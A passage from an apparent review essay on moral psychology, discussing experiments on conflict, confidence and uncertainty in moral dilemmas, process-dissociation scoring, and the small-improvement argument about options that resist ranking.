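A defender of the fixed order could reply that people had already corrected themselves before they moved the mouse. Koop worried that participants in his first experiment might guess the proposed act from the story, so in the second he put two acts and their consequences in the answer boxes. But the stories still gave people plenty to think about before the answers appeared. In one, you are in a damaged submarine and running out of air, and you read that opening a hatch would save you and most of the crew but crush an unconscious crewmember below. People could easily make a quick correction while reading that sentence, and the mouse movements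 would not record it.

After the first experiment, participants rated the difficulty of each dilemma from 1 to 9. The pointer had taken a more curved path and reversed more often on the dilemmas they rated as harder, but its path did not differ in this way between personal and impersonal dilemmas. This is some evidence that felt difficulty is real and that the standard categories miss it. The measure is not independent of response time, because a wandering pointer takes longer to arrive, but it also shows direction, which response time does not. The pointer might also wander when someone hardly cares which answer she gives.

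### Swapping the numbers

Swapping the numbers in the switch case removes the conflict. If the trolley is heading for one person and you can divert it towards five, the rule against killing and the concern for outcomes both favour leaving the switch alone. The two versions are almost the same length and describe the same act, so a difference in how people respond to them is unlikely to come from reading time or confusion about the scenario.

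Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, used pairs like this to test whether people who give the deontological response have noticed the outcomes. On a strictly sequential account, these people can feel that killing is wrong and stop there, without considering outcomes. They should then be just as confident when refusing to kill lets five people die as when it saves five people.

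Each participant in the first study read four dilemmas, two with a conflict and two without. Participants were willing to sacrifice a smaller group for a larger one in 80% of answers to the conflict dilemmas, but were willing to sacrifice the larger group in only about 12% of answers to the others, so they had understood the numbers. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. People who refused to make the sacrifice were 0.66 points less confident in the conflict version than in the version without conflict. In a second study, which asked whether the act was morally acceptable instead of whether the person would do it, the drop was 0.64 points. In a third, people rated how hard the decision was and how conflicted they felt. Among those who refused the sacrifice, these ratings were higher in the conflict version by 0.57 and 0.62 points, respectively.

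These differences are modest, about 10 to 12%, but they appear in all three studies. People who gave the deontological response took about as long on the version without conflict as on the one with it, so the differences are a sign of conflict that doesn't depend on slower responses. But Białek and De Neys suggest that the times may have been similar because their timer also counted the seconds people spent reading the second half of the story. In an earlier study, they started the clock after the whole text, and people were slower when there was a conflict.

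The comparison is cleanest for people who refuse the sacrifice, because they press "no" in both versions. Those who approve of it press "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, so their lower confidence (by 0.33 points in the first study and 0.60 in the second) might come from agreeing to act. Limiting the comparison to those who refuse leaves rather few people. Most participants in the first study approved of the sacrifice, so its main result is based on 48 people.

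The ratings also have a high baseline. In the third study, people rated their feeling of conflict at about 4 out of 7 even when they refused to kill five to save one. Somebody still dies in that story, and a person may feel bad about it without doubting what to do. A rating of 5 for a single dilemma is therefore little evidence, on its own, of a clash between the rule and the outcome. The evidence is the extra half point or so that appears when the numbers change. People's ratings of conflict and difficulty were also so closely correlated (r = 0.83) that they can hardly serve as separate markers.

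### Do people have to work out that five is more than one?

People who refuse to sacrifice one person evidently notice the five who would die, but they might do so by deliberating. Białek and De Neys tested this by showing participants a pattern of dots halfway through each story, which they had to remember until they had answered and given their rating. Half the participants saw five dots scattered over a grid of 16 squares, and the others saw an easier pattern of four dots in a line. If people need to reason before the greater number of deaths bothers them, those with the harder pattern should feel less conflict.

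People felt just as much conflict under memory load. When Białek and De Neys pooled the three studies, the data favoured a model in which load had no effect on conflict over one in which it did, by a factor of at least 32. The load did make people less willing to sacrifice one for five in the first study, but it had no such effect on judgments of acceptability in the other two.

Białek and De Neys conclude that people have two intuitions, one against killing and one in favour of saving more lives. Alternatively, the dots may have distracted people but left them able to think, since comparing five with one takes little memory. Nobody had to answer quickly, and participants with the harder pattern typically spent between 14 and 18 seconds on the second half of the story, including reading it.

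In experiments published in 2019, Bago and De Neys had people give the first answer that came to mind, under a strict deadline and while remembering a complex pattern, and then give a second answer with no time limit. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, reports that the vast majority of people whose second answer was consequentialist had already given that answer the first time, so they had no deontological answer to override.

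The result is compatible with Cummins and Cummins, who found some movement towards consequentialist responses between a rushed answer and a considered one, since a minority can change their answers while most people keep theirs. Some people may keep their first answer only to seem consistent, which would make first intuitions look more stable than they are. Still, if people usually had to reason their way to the consequentialist response, few would reach it under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots.

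De Neys warns against assuming that the second answer is correct, since careful thought can make answers worse even in arithmetic. Beilock and DeCaro asked people whether sums like (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. You can calculate the answer, or guess that there's no remainder because all the numbers are even. On problems where the guess works, people with lower scores on tests of cognitive capacity did better than the others, who were more likely to calculate and sometimes made mistakes. If someone changes her mind about the footbridge after a minute's thought, the change shows that her first answer was unstable, but not that the second is better.

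### Torn or indifferent

Besides whether conflict is present, a researcher may want to know how strong each side is. The usual single scale hides this, a problem that Gawronski and Conway call the non-independence of the two judgments. Conway argues more generally in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* that if aversion to harm and concern for outcomes both contribute to every judgment, it is a mistake to treat the judgment as a measure of either one.

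*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) dealt with this by adapting process dissociation, a procedure Jacoby introduced in 1991. Participants received two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, harming someone leads to a better outcome, so the rule against harm conflicts with the outcome. In a congruent dilemma, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both considerations oppose it. Pushing the stranger off the footbridge to save five lives is incongruent, and pushing him off to save five people from bruises would be congruent.

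The model assumes that concern for the outcome determines a person's answer with probability U (for "utilitarian"). When it doesn't, aversion to the harm determines the answer with probability D (for "deontological"). When neither does, the person accepts the harm. In congruent dilemmas both considerations lead her to reject it, and in incongruent ones only D does:

P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

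P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each reject harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas. They would look identical in an ordinary experiment, but Anna rejects harm in 95% of the congruent dilemmas and Ben in only 60%.

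| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Anna responds strongly to both considerations, and her even split comes from the conflict between them. Ben accepts harm in four out of ten cases where it does little or no good, which suggests that he is nearly indifferent to both considerations. His D of 0.56 is only slightly above the 0.50 that flipping a coin would produce.

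The separate scores also explain some odd results. Conway reports that people with antisocial traits such as psychopathy, who give more consequentialist responses to the usual dilemmas, have lower D scores but no higher U scores. Their responses therefore reflect less concern about the harm rather than more concern for saving lives. People who attach more importance to being moral score higher on both, so the two tendencies cancel out in their ordinary judgments.

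### Objections to the scores

Conway and Gawronski's best evidence that U and D measure different things is that they could change each score without changing the other. A memory task lowered U but not D, and a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D but not U. Patil and colleagues used the same method in several of the studies that linked better reasoning with concern for outcomes but not with aversion to harm. This pattern would be surprising if the scores were arbitrary products of the algebra. The memory task result is the weaker part of this evidence, because the 2024 meta-analysis found only a small average effect on such scores, and the true effect may be zero.

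The formulas also give priority to concern for outcomes, so aversion to harm affects a judgment only when concern for outcomes doesn't determine it. Nothing in the mouse-tracking results supports this order, and reversing it changes the scores. If aversion to harm comes first, D is just the rate of rejection in incongruent dilemmas, so Anna and Ben both get 0.50. Their U scores become 0.90 and 0.20. Anna cares much more about outcomes than Ben does in either order, but her score for aversion to harm is higher than his only when concern for outcomes comes first.

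As in ordinary dilemmas, a dislike of intervening can be mistaken for aversion to harm. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues accepted this point in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* and developed a model that scores sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. To separate the last two, researchers need dilemmas in which the norm requires action as well as ones in which it forbids action. Because the model has three scores to estimate, a typical experiment includes enough dilemmas to estimate them for a group but not for each person.

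Results with the newer scores don't always support the idea that reasoning favours outcome-based answers. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If that result holds up, someone torn between a rule and an outcome may have good reasons on both sides, rather than a feeling on one side and reasoning on the other. Greene's fallback position in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, that an emotional response competes with a rational one, fits this result less well than it fits the mouse-tracking results, because it links reasons mainly with outcomes.

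Both models also depend on participants reading the dilemmas as the researchers do. If a participant thinks the benefit in a congruent dilemma is large enough to justify the harm, he will accept the harm because he cares about outcomes, but the formula will lower his score for concern about outcomes. Quinlan and Cohen object that in ordinary dilemmas the experimenter decides in advance what each answer means, and that objection applies here too. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the benefit in congruent dilemmas very small, though such cases may be so easy that people hardly think about them.

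### Scoring the person and scoring the dilemma

Even Anna may not have felt torn. Her scores summarise her answers to many dilemmas, and she might have been sure of every one. For example, she might refuse whenever she would have to touch the victim and agree whenever she could use a switch. She would then reject half of the incongruent dilemmas without any doubt. Her scores show that both considerations can influence her, but we would have to ask her whether she felt a conflict over any particular dilemma.

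The same problem gets worse if researchers score dilemmas this way. They could give a large group a congruent and an incongruent version of one dilemma and put the group's rejection rates into the formulas. Suppose half the group always follows the rule and the other half always favours the better outcome. Everyone rejects the harm in the congruent version and half reject it in the incongruent one, so U is 0.5 and D is 1. These scores make the dilemma appear to set two powerful considerations against each other in people's minds, even though nobody in the group is torn between them.

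A more promising way to score a dilemma, suggested by Białek and De Neys's design, is to measure how much more conflicted people feel about it than about the same story with the numbers swapped. Each person reports on her own decision, so disagreement between two confident groups would not produce a high score. Białek and De Neys used only four dilemmas and averaged over them, so their results don't show whether the score would rank dilemmas consistently. The score also requires a story with numbers to swap. The question of whether an eleven-year-old may refuse an operation has none, so a researcher would have to find another change that removes one side of the conflict and leaves everything else the same.

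## Low confidence: doubts about facts, doubts about values and weak opinions

A confidence rating is easier to collect than the conflict score just described. A researcher can ask for one after any question, such as whether an eleven-year-old may refuse an operation, without writing a second version of the story. But people can be unsure for many reasons, and a number between 0 and 100 doesn't show which one applies.

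### How right a first answer feels

Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognition in moral decisions*, studied how people feel about their first reactions. In two studies, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each moral dilemma and rated how right it felt. They then had more time to think and could change their answer. The procedure resembles the two-answer experiments of Bago and De Neys, but Vega, Mata and colleagues were mainly interested in the rating.

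People whose first answer felt less right spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. A confidence rating can therefore partly replace asking the question twice. Ratings should be low in the wavering group imagined earlier and high in the divided one. One weakness of this evidence is that the second answer came soon after the rating, and people may feel freer to change an answer when they have just admitted to being unsure of it than when they have just claimed to be certain.

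Vega and colleagues found that extreme judgments, meaning those far from the middle of the scale, came faster and felt more right than moderate ones, whether they favoured the rule or the outcome. This matches the response times, which were longest for people who were nearly indifferent. The type of answer did not consistently predict how right it felt. If consequentialist answers came from overriding a gut reaction, people might be expected to feel less sure of them.

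The feeling of rightness can also change for reasons unrelated to morality. According to *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), it depends mostly on how easily an answer comes to mind, and much less on what the answer is. The paper's two preregistered studies compared people's responses to moral dilemmas in their native language and in a foreign one. Neither study found the slightly more consequentialist responses in a foreign language that earlier studies had found. In the first study, people using the foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure of both their first and final answers, and changed their minds more often.

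Translating a dilemma leaves the moral question as it was, so these extra doubts were probably not about morality. People may have been less sure because the text was harder to read, or because using a foreign language made them anxious. In the second study, the effect on confidence depended on how well people knew the language and which set of dilemmas they read. In both studies, though, people took longer to reconsider answers that felt less right and changed them more often, as Vega and colleagues also found. A low rating is therefore a fairly good sign that an answer is unstable, but an awkwardly written dilemma could produce the same instability.

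### Strong opinions and confident ones

The link between extremity and confidence also appears outside trolley problems. Heinzelmann and Tran's *Extremists are more confident* reports it in five studies, most of them about the ethics of genetic technology. In a typical question, people said on a six-point scale how far they agreed that genetic tests are impermissible even if a hereditary disease runs in the family, then rated their confidence in that answer. Four of the studies measured confidence directly, and the table gives its correlation with extremity, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

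| Study | People analysed | Items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pilot | 79 | 32 moral statements and short cases | 0.63 |
| Workshops for teenagers | 33 | 35 moral claims | 0.57 |
| The same workshops | 33 | 12 factual claims | 0.70 |
| Consumer conference | 16 | 6 moral claims | 0.75 |
| Chat experiment | 48 | 18 moral claims | 0.59 |

(The pilot used a different type of correlation coefficient from the others, so its figure isn't strictly comparable.)

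The remaining study recorded only response times. People in a brain scanner judged how good or bad the actions in 24 pictures were, and how beautiful, how fast and how old the pictures or actions seemed. They made more extreme judgments more quickly in all four cases. Heinzelmann and Tran treat this as further evidence about confidence, since confident people tend to answer quickly. But people can answer quickly for other reasons, so this study adds less than the other four.

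Part of the correlation may come from asking people the same thing twice. If somebody "strongly agrees" that a cancer treatment requires sequencing a patient's genome, she presumably means she is sure it does. With a moral claim, the phrase could also mean that she thinks the matter is serious. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril separate these meanings in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, using the philosopher Michael Smith's terms. Certitude is how sure you are that an act is wrong, and importance is how wrong you think it is. You may be as sure that lying to a friend for personal gain is wrong as you are that killing an innocent person is wrong, even though you think the killing is far worse.

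Certitude and importance usually rise together, though not always. In the chat experiment, people rated each practice on a scale from "morally good" to "morally bad", which measures importance more than agreement. Each step away from the middle was still associated with about 14 more percentage points of confidence.

A simple model shows why this might happen even if everybody is reasonable. Suppose people judge how good or bad an act is on a scale from −10 to 10, and know that their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. Someone who puts an act at −8 should be 99.6% confident that it is bad, because only an unusually large error could have moved the estimate across zero. Someone who puts it at −1 should be only 63% confident. The second person may have thought just as hard, and she allows for the same margin of error. She is less confident only because her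 estimate is closer to zero.

Suppose a third person puts the same act at +8. He will be 99.6% confident that it is good. If the question has a right answer, either he or the person at −8 is wrong, and we can't tell which from their confidence. In this model, people base their confidence on their own estimate, so if the estimate is badly wrong, the confidence is misplaced too. Heinzelmann and Tran found high confidence at both ends of their scales, as the model predicts. Confidence may therefore show how strong a person's opinion is without showing whether it is right.

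Heinzelmann and Tran consider two other explanations. People with extreme views may simply have more evidence for them, although the researchers concede they have no data to support this. Or some people may choose a moderate rating because they have no opinion. A person who has never thought about genetic tests on breeding horses has to tick something, and a box near the middle is the natural choice. Someone else may tick the same box after much thought because she firmly believes the tests are slightly objectionable. The average confidence for that box then combines people who have no opinion with people who firmly hold a moderate one.

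This mixture is a serious problem for a scale of difficulty, because moral questions would look hard whether people had never considered them or were well informed and found the reasons closely balanced. Average confidence was also above the middle of the confidence scale even for moderate views, although the researchers changed the wording to try to lower it. With most ratings near the top, small differences between items would decide much of the ranking.

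### What discussion does to confidence

Many philosophers think you should become less confident when you learn that someone as well informed as you disagrees, but others think you may remain as confident as before. Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*, tested what people do. Their participants were the teenagers in the table above. Seventeen spent a weekend learning about and discussing the ethics of genetic technology, and 16 attended a workshop on project management.

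The first group disagreed about many of the questions, but their average confidence in their moral answers rose from 71% to 80%. In the other group, average confidence barely changed (68% to 70%). The first group's answers also became more extreme, with the share at either end of the scale rising from 19% to 26%.

This was a small experiment, and the teenagers chose their own workshops. The statistical tests also treated more than 500 pairs of answers from only 17 people as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Confidence may have risen because of the workshop's expert talks rather than the discussion. The chat experiment is a better test of the effect of discussion. Its 48 students rated 18 claims, discussed nine of them, chosen at random, online with other students, and then rated all 18 again. Confidence rose by about 4 percentage points more for the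 discussed claims than for the others (95% interval 0.7 to 7.5). Opinions on the discussed claims also moved closer together, which might give people a decent reason to be more confident.

Higher confidence need not mean better judgment. People who attended the genetics workshop corrected more false beliefs than the control group did, but their confidence also rose, from 51% to 74% over all the factual statements and from 43% to 69% on those they got wrong. They were still less confident when they were wrong than they were on average, but the gap shrank from about 9 points to 5.

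The same comparison can't be made for the moral claims, because there is no agreed list of mistaken answers. Judged by confidence alone, the moral questions became easier over the weekend. The teenagers may have come to understand the questions better, or they may just have grown used to defending their opinions.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about values

Many readers of a dilemma doubt that the proposed act would work. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020), most participants did not treat the stated outcomes as certain. Participants were less willing to sacrifice anyone when the text said an outcome "will" happen than when it gave the chance as 100%.

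However, factual doubts don't always make people morally unsure. Theisen (2024) discusses mandatory vaccination in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*. Someone who thinks compulsion is wrong whatever its effects may know very little about a vaccine's side effects and still be sure the policy is wrong. The same ignorance matters a great deal for someone who judges the policy by its effects. Asking people how likely the side effects are would therefore not reveal why they are unsure.

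Theisen and Germar (2024), in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, asked people directly what made a moral judgment difficult. On their questionnaire, people rate statements about a particular case on a seven-point scale. Some statements describe empirical uncertainty, such as "The moral evaluation of the action is difficult because some facts are unclear", and others describe normative uncertainty, such as "I am unsure how to apply my moral concepts to this situation". Nine philosophers who had published on the subject checked whether the statements fitted this distinction, and ten other people read the statements aloud and explained how they understood them.

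A questionnaire tested on a single dilemma might measure only a peculiarity of that dilemma. Theisen and Germar therefore asked each participant to describe an action, from their own or someone else's experience, that was hard to judge. They offered examples to start from, such as visiting your family when you might infect them with a virus, or helping a struggling classmate to cheat. They analysed answers from 265 people, mostly recruited through German university mailing lists.

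They then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, and found three groups. Two concerned facts (a lack of information and unclear consequences), and the third was normative uncertainty. If moral doubt were a single feeling, people who agreed strongly with one statement would tend to agree with all of them, and they would have found only one group.

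For the second study, Theisen and Germar wrote their own cases to vary one source of doubt at a time. Each of 402 people judged eight scenarios, set either on an oil ship or in a company. Half of the scenarios had uncertain empirical information, and half had a strong conflict of values. The statements fell into the same three groups as before. Uncertain information mainly raised the two factual scores, and value conflict mainly raised the normative one.

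Each change also affected the other type of score, though less strongly. Theisen and Germar suggest that the scores partly measure how unsure people are overall, and the separation became clearer when they allowed for this. Perhaps the two kinds of doubt also increase each other. If you can't decide between two values, you may look for a fact that would settle the choice, and then notice how little you know.

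All three scores were strongly related to low overall certainty, so an ordinary confidence rating does not distinguish them. The questionnaire separates factual doubts from the rest but does not subdivide normative uncertainty. The normative uncertainty scale includes both the statement about applying moral concepts and one about having conflicting moral views. Someone might agree with the first because they have not thought the case through or because they have concluded that the concepts give no definite answer. One of the philosophers also objected that some statements seemed to describe a lack of moral expertise. A high score for normative uncertainty could therefore come from cognitive difficulty, value conflict or indeterminacy.

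There is also a difference between being unsure about a value and being unsure what to do. Theisen illustrates this with a doctor who is 70% confident that a 12-week-old fetus lacks the moral status that would make abortion wrong. Suppose that it would be very bad to perform the abortion if the fetus has that status (−100), and less bad to refuse if it doesn't (−40), while the other two outcomes are neutral. Some philosophers recommend weighting each value by its probability:

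perform: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−100) = −30

refuse: 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 = −28

By this rule the doctor should refuse, but only just, and changing −40 to −50 would reverse the result. Philosophers dispute the rule, partly because it assumes that different moral views can share one scale of value. But the example shows how a doctor could be fairly confident about the moral status of the fetus and nearly undecided about the abortion. If a researcher asks only "How confident are you?", the doctor might report either level of confidence.

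### Three people with the same rating

Suppose a doctor discovers that an 80-year-old man has an untreatable cancer. His daughter asks the doctor to say nothing until after his grandson's wedding next month. Should the doctor tell him now? Clara, David and Emma all say yes, each with a confidence of 55 out of 100.

Clara thinks the doctor should do whatever the man would want, but she can't tell whether he would want to know. David assumes the man would want to know, but also that the news would spoil the man's last family wedding. David can't decide whether the man's right to know outweighs the kindness of waiting. Emma doesn't think a month matters much either way and picked an answer because the form required one.

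A good follow-up question would settle the facts and then ask about each side separately: "Suppose he would want to know now, and that the news would make him miserable at the wedding. From 0 to 10, how strong is the case for telling him now, and how strong is the case for waiting?"

| | Confidence at first | Case for telling him now | Case for waiting | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 55 | 9 | 1 | facts |
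| David | 55 | 9 | 8 | conflicting duties |
| Emma | 55 | 2 | 2 | little concern |

The researcher has to supply facts that remove the ignorance but leave the conflict in place. If the researcher added that the man would take the news calmly, David would also lose his reason to wait, and he would look like Clara.

The question doesn't separate everybody. Frank also gives 9 and 8, but he has concluded that neither choice is better than the other. He is quite sure of this, but he reports low confidence in "yes" because the form gave him no way to say so. To distinguish him from David, a researcher would have to ask whether he believes there is a right answer he hasn't found.

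### Unsure of what?

Philosophers who write about normative uncertainty tend to treat it as uncertainty about a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but many people might say there is no such truth. In two studies, Theisen asked people what it would mean to be unsure about concrete moral issues. They could choose this realist reading, or say that they would be unsure what their culture accepts or what their own values are. They could also describe the state as ambivalence, meaning that their attitudes conflict and there is no fact to be unsure about.

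In the first study, ambivalence was the most common choice. Theisen then reworded the options to sharpen the contrast, and in more than two thirds of cases in the second study, people chose a reading that refers to their culture's values or their own. The change suggests that people's views on this are not very settled and are affected by how the options are worded. But in both studies only a minority chose the realist reading. When Theisen asked what the aim of resolving such uncertainty would be, the most common answer was to learn about oneself and one's own views.

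Other evidence nonetheless suggests that people treat moral confidence much like confidence about facts. If the next drink must be tea or coffee and you are 70% sure it will be tea, you should be 30% sure it will be coffee. Desires don't have to add up to 100%, because you can want both drinks very much. Cohen and colleagues asked some people about a moral claim and others about its opposite, so that nobody could deliberately make the two numbers add up. By this measure, moral confidence resembled belief more than desire.

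The two findings are compatible. "I am 70% sure that this is wrong" could express a belief about what your own values imply, and the probabilities you give to beliefs about yourself should add up like any others. On that reading, a low rating from somebody like David means that he hasn't yet worked out how much he cares about honesty and how much about kindness. Theisen's results don't show that moral questions lack objective answers, since people's theories about morality could be mistaken. But they do show that researchers can't assume a participant who reports 70% confidence means a 70% chance of having found such an answer.

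### Why nobody can check the ratings

Psychologists normally judge confidence ratings by their calibration. A well-calibrated person is right, for example, about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% confident. A researcher could check this for questions like the one about the clinic with twelve doses by collecting all the answers that people gave with 80% confidence and counting how many were correct. This check isn't possible for the question of whether to tell the man about his cancer, because it has no accepted answer.

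One substitute is to treat the majority's answer as correct. But Heinzelmann and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence reflected how far others agreed with them, even about matters of preference. If moral confidence works the same way, people will look well calibrated against the majority whether or not the majority is right.

Another substitute is to compare people's confidence with their own later answers. Vega and colleagues did this, in effect, when they showed that the feeling of rightness predicts whether someone will keep an answer. But a person who was certain of a mistaken view and never changed it would pass this test perfectly.

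Researchers could also measure calibration on moral questions with uncontroversial answers, such as the photograph version of the footbridge case. Nearly everyone would be confident and correct, so the results would reveal little about what 55% confidence means when people disagree. If a question has no determinate answer, a confidence rating has no success rate to match.

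## The small-improvement test: close calls and options that resist ranking

Someone who can't choose between two options may be facing a close call, where the options are nearly equal in value. Or the options may resist ranking, so that neither is better and yet they aren't equal. Either case could produce long response times and low confidence. Philosophers tell the two apart by making one option slightly better and asking whether that settles the choice.

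Suppose two law firms that you like equally offer you a job. If one of them adds two days of holiday, you will probably choose that one. Now suppose you are choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as an artist, and you think neither is better. Two more days of holiday would make the legal career a little better, but they probably wouldn't convince you that it is better than the artistic one.

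The small-improvement argument uses cases like this to show that the two careers were never equal. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, set it out with three premises:

1. Being a lawyer is neither better nor worse than being an artist.
2. Being a lawyer with two extra days of holiday is neither better nor worse than being an artist.
3. Being a lawyer with the extra holiday is better than being a lawyer without it.

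If the two careers were exactly equal, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career is better than the ordinary one (premise 3), so it would also be better than the artist's career, which contradicts premise 2. The careers are therefore not equal, and neither is better than the other (premise 1).

As Chang (2017) insists in *Hard Choices*, the argument works only if every comparison is made in the same respect. If the question is which career is better as a career, the improvement has to make the legal career better as a career, so a bribe for answering "lawyer" wouldn't count.

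### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that people who accept all three premises don't know which career is better. Donald Regan holds that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. On this view, there is a right answer even if nobody can find it.

Ignorance could produce all three judgments, as an invented example shows. Suppose you think law and art are equally likely to be the better career, but your estimate of the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the extra holiday is worth 1 point, it raises the probability that law is better from 50% to only 54%, so you would hardly conclude that law is better. But you can be certain that law with the holiday is better than law without it, because whatever you don't know about law applies equally to both. For two similar law firms, the standard deviation might be half a point, and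 the same holiday would raise the probability that the firm offering it is better from 50% to 98%.

Chang replies that in some hard choices there is nothing left to find out. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding enough whipped cream to make the pie noticeably better still doesn't make it taste better than the sorbet. You can't easily be ignorant here, because the question is only how the desserts taste to you now.

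John Broome explains these cases by arguing that "better than" is vague. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness* (Broome, 2021), he compares it to "redder than", since two colours may not seem equally red even though neither seems redder. On this view there is no determinate fact about which career is better, just as there may be no particular day on which a child becomes old enough to refuse an operation. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Chang objects that if it were indeterminate what you should do, you could rationally settle the matter any way you liked, and the choice would stop being hard. A defender could answer that arbitrary lines are hard to draw when a lot depends on them.

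Joseph Raz thinks that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them, so there is no best career to discover, however long you think. He still believes you can choose rationally. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, he says, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it. Chang responds that if your wanting the pear is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and the pear would have come out better.

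One objection concerns the value of whole lives. According to *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), two lives can't be incomparable for the person who might live them if certain principles about good outcomes are true. One of these principles is that if two lives are incomparable, the outcomes that contain them are too.

Chang's own explanation is parity. The sorbet and the pie are about equally tasty overall but delicious in very different ways. She says the difference between them has a size but no direction, whereas the difference between sorbet and mud has both. The desserts are still comparable, since a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. When options are on a par, neither is the right choice in advance. But you can commit yourself to one, such as a career in philosophy for its intellectual excitement, and Chang thinks this commitment gives you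 a new reason to choose it. Two people in the same position could then correctly choose different careers.

The argument is a poor way to choose among these explanations. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that it does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy that comes from vague comparisons. Judging by the invented numbers above, it also seems not to distinguish either of these from ignorance.

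### Lawyers, artists and extra holidays

Messerli and Reuter tested whether ordinary people make the judgments that philosophers attribute to them. They gave 99 people recruited online the choice between law and art, and 97 others a choice between careers at two law firms, Smith and Partners and Jones and Partners. Everyone answered three questions, one for each of the three premises. For each pair of options, people could say that the first was better, worse, or neither better nor worse.

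In the law-and-art group, 42 people said neither career was better. Of these, 33 (79%) still said so after the legal career gained two extra holidays. In the other group, 92 people said neither firm was better, but only 9 of them (10%) still said so after one firm added the holidays. Most of the rest now preferred that firm.

A second experiment tested leisure choices instead of work choices, with a dollar instead of holidays as the small improvement. Of 41 people who had no preference between going out with friends and doing sport, 60% still had none when a night out came with a dollar. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77% of those with no initial preference chose a club once a dollar was on offer.

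Philosophers usually say that anyone who accepts all three premises violates transitivity. Here, transitivity means that if the improved legal career is better than the ordinary one, and the artist's career is not better than the ordinary one, then the improved legal career is better than the artist's. Of the 33 people who were unmoved by the holidays, 20 (61%) violated this principle by saying that law with the holidays was better than law without them, which was not significantly more than half. In the experiment with friends and sport, the figure was 71%, which was significantly more than half. If options can be incomparable or on a par, the principle is false and people are right to ignore it, even though the word "violation" suggests a mistake.

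The results for the careers and the law firms differ greatly, as the philosophers predicted. But most of the 99 people who considered law and art preferred one career, and only 20 accepted all three premises. The philosophical argument requires only some such cases. The low number does matter to a researcher who wants to classify questions, because one person may be unable to rank two options that another ranks easily.

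The answer form also had no box for "I don't know", so people who were unsure may well have ticked "neither better nor worse". Messerli and Reuter give two reasons to doubt that ignorance explains the answers. First, people know what an evening with friends or an hour of sport is like, yet the results for those were similar to the results for careers. Second, they think it implausible that people would still fail to detect their own preference after an improvement. The second reason is weak, because a small improvement barely reduces a large uncertainty, as the change from 50% to 54% showed.

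### How many days would it take?

Messerli and Reuter also tried to test whether people treat such options as strictly incomparable. If law and architecture can't be compared, they argued, someone who picks law because of extra holidays must really be choosing the holidays. People who care more about holidays should then need fewer of them to pick law. They expected little or no such relation if the careers are roughly equal or on a par.

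Messerli and Reuter asked 155 people to compare a career as a lawyer with one as an architect. The 71 who said that neither was better then said how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, it would take for them to choose one particular career, and rated how important holidays were to them. On average they wanted about nine days, which is a lot for people who see the careers as exactly equal. The correlation between the number of days and the importance of holidays was −0.07 and not significant. Messerli and Reuter conclude that people don't treat these two careers as strictly incomparable, but acknowledge that other hard cases might differ.

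The evidence for this conclusion is thin. With 71 people, a correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.30 and 0.17. Participants also couldn't answer on the scale that no number of holidays would be enough, the answer that most clearly suggests incomparability.

Parity makes the same prediction, that people who care more about holidays will need fewer extra days off for law to become the better career. Suppose law is on a par with another career and would have to improve by 12 points to become better. Someone who values each day of holiday at 3 points needs four days, and someone who values it at 1 point needs twelve. The missing correlation therefore either counts against both views or suggests that the ratings were poor measures of how much people value a day off.

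### Tossing a coin

Tossing a coin seems a sensible way to choose between two equally good options, but several philosophers have claimed that it is not sensible in hard cases. Peter Schaber says we would find a coin toss inappropriate, while Chang makes the stronger claim that it would be irrational.

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked people to name two drinks, two events or two university courses that they couldn't rank. They then offered a 5% discount on one of the two, and asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to make the original choice. The table shows how many people said yes.

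| Choice | People for whom the discount settled it | People for whom it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Courses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

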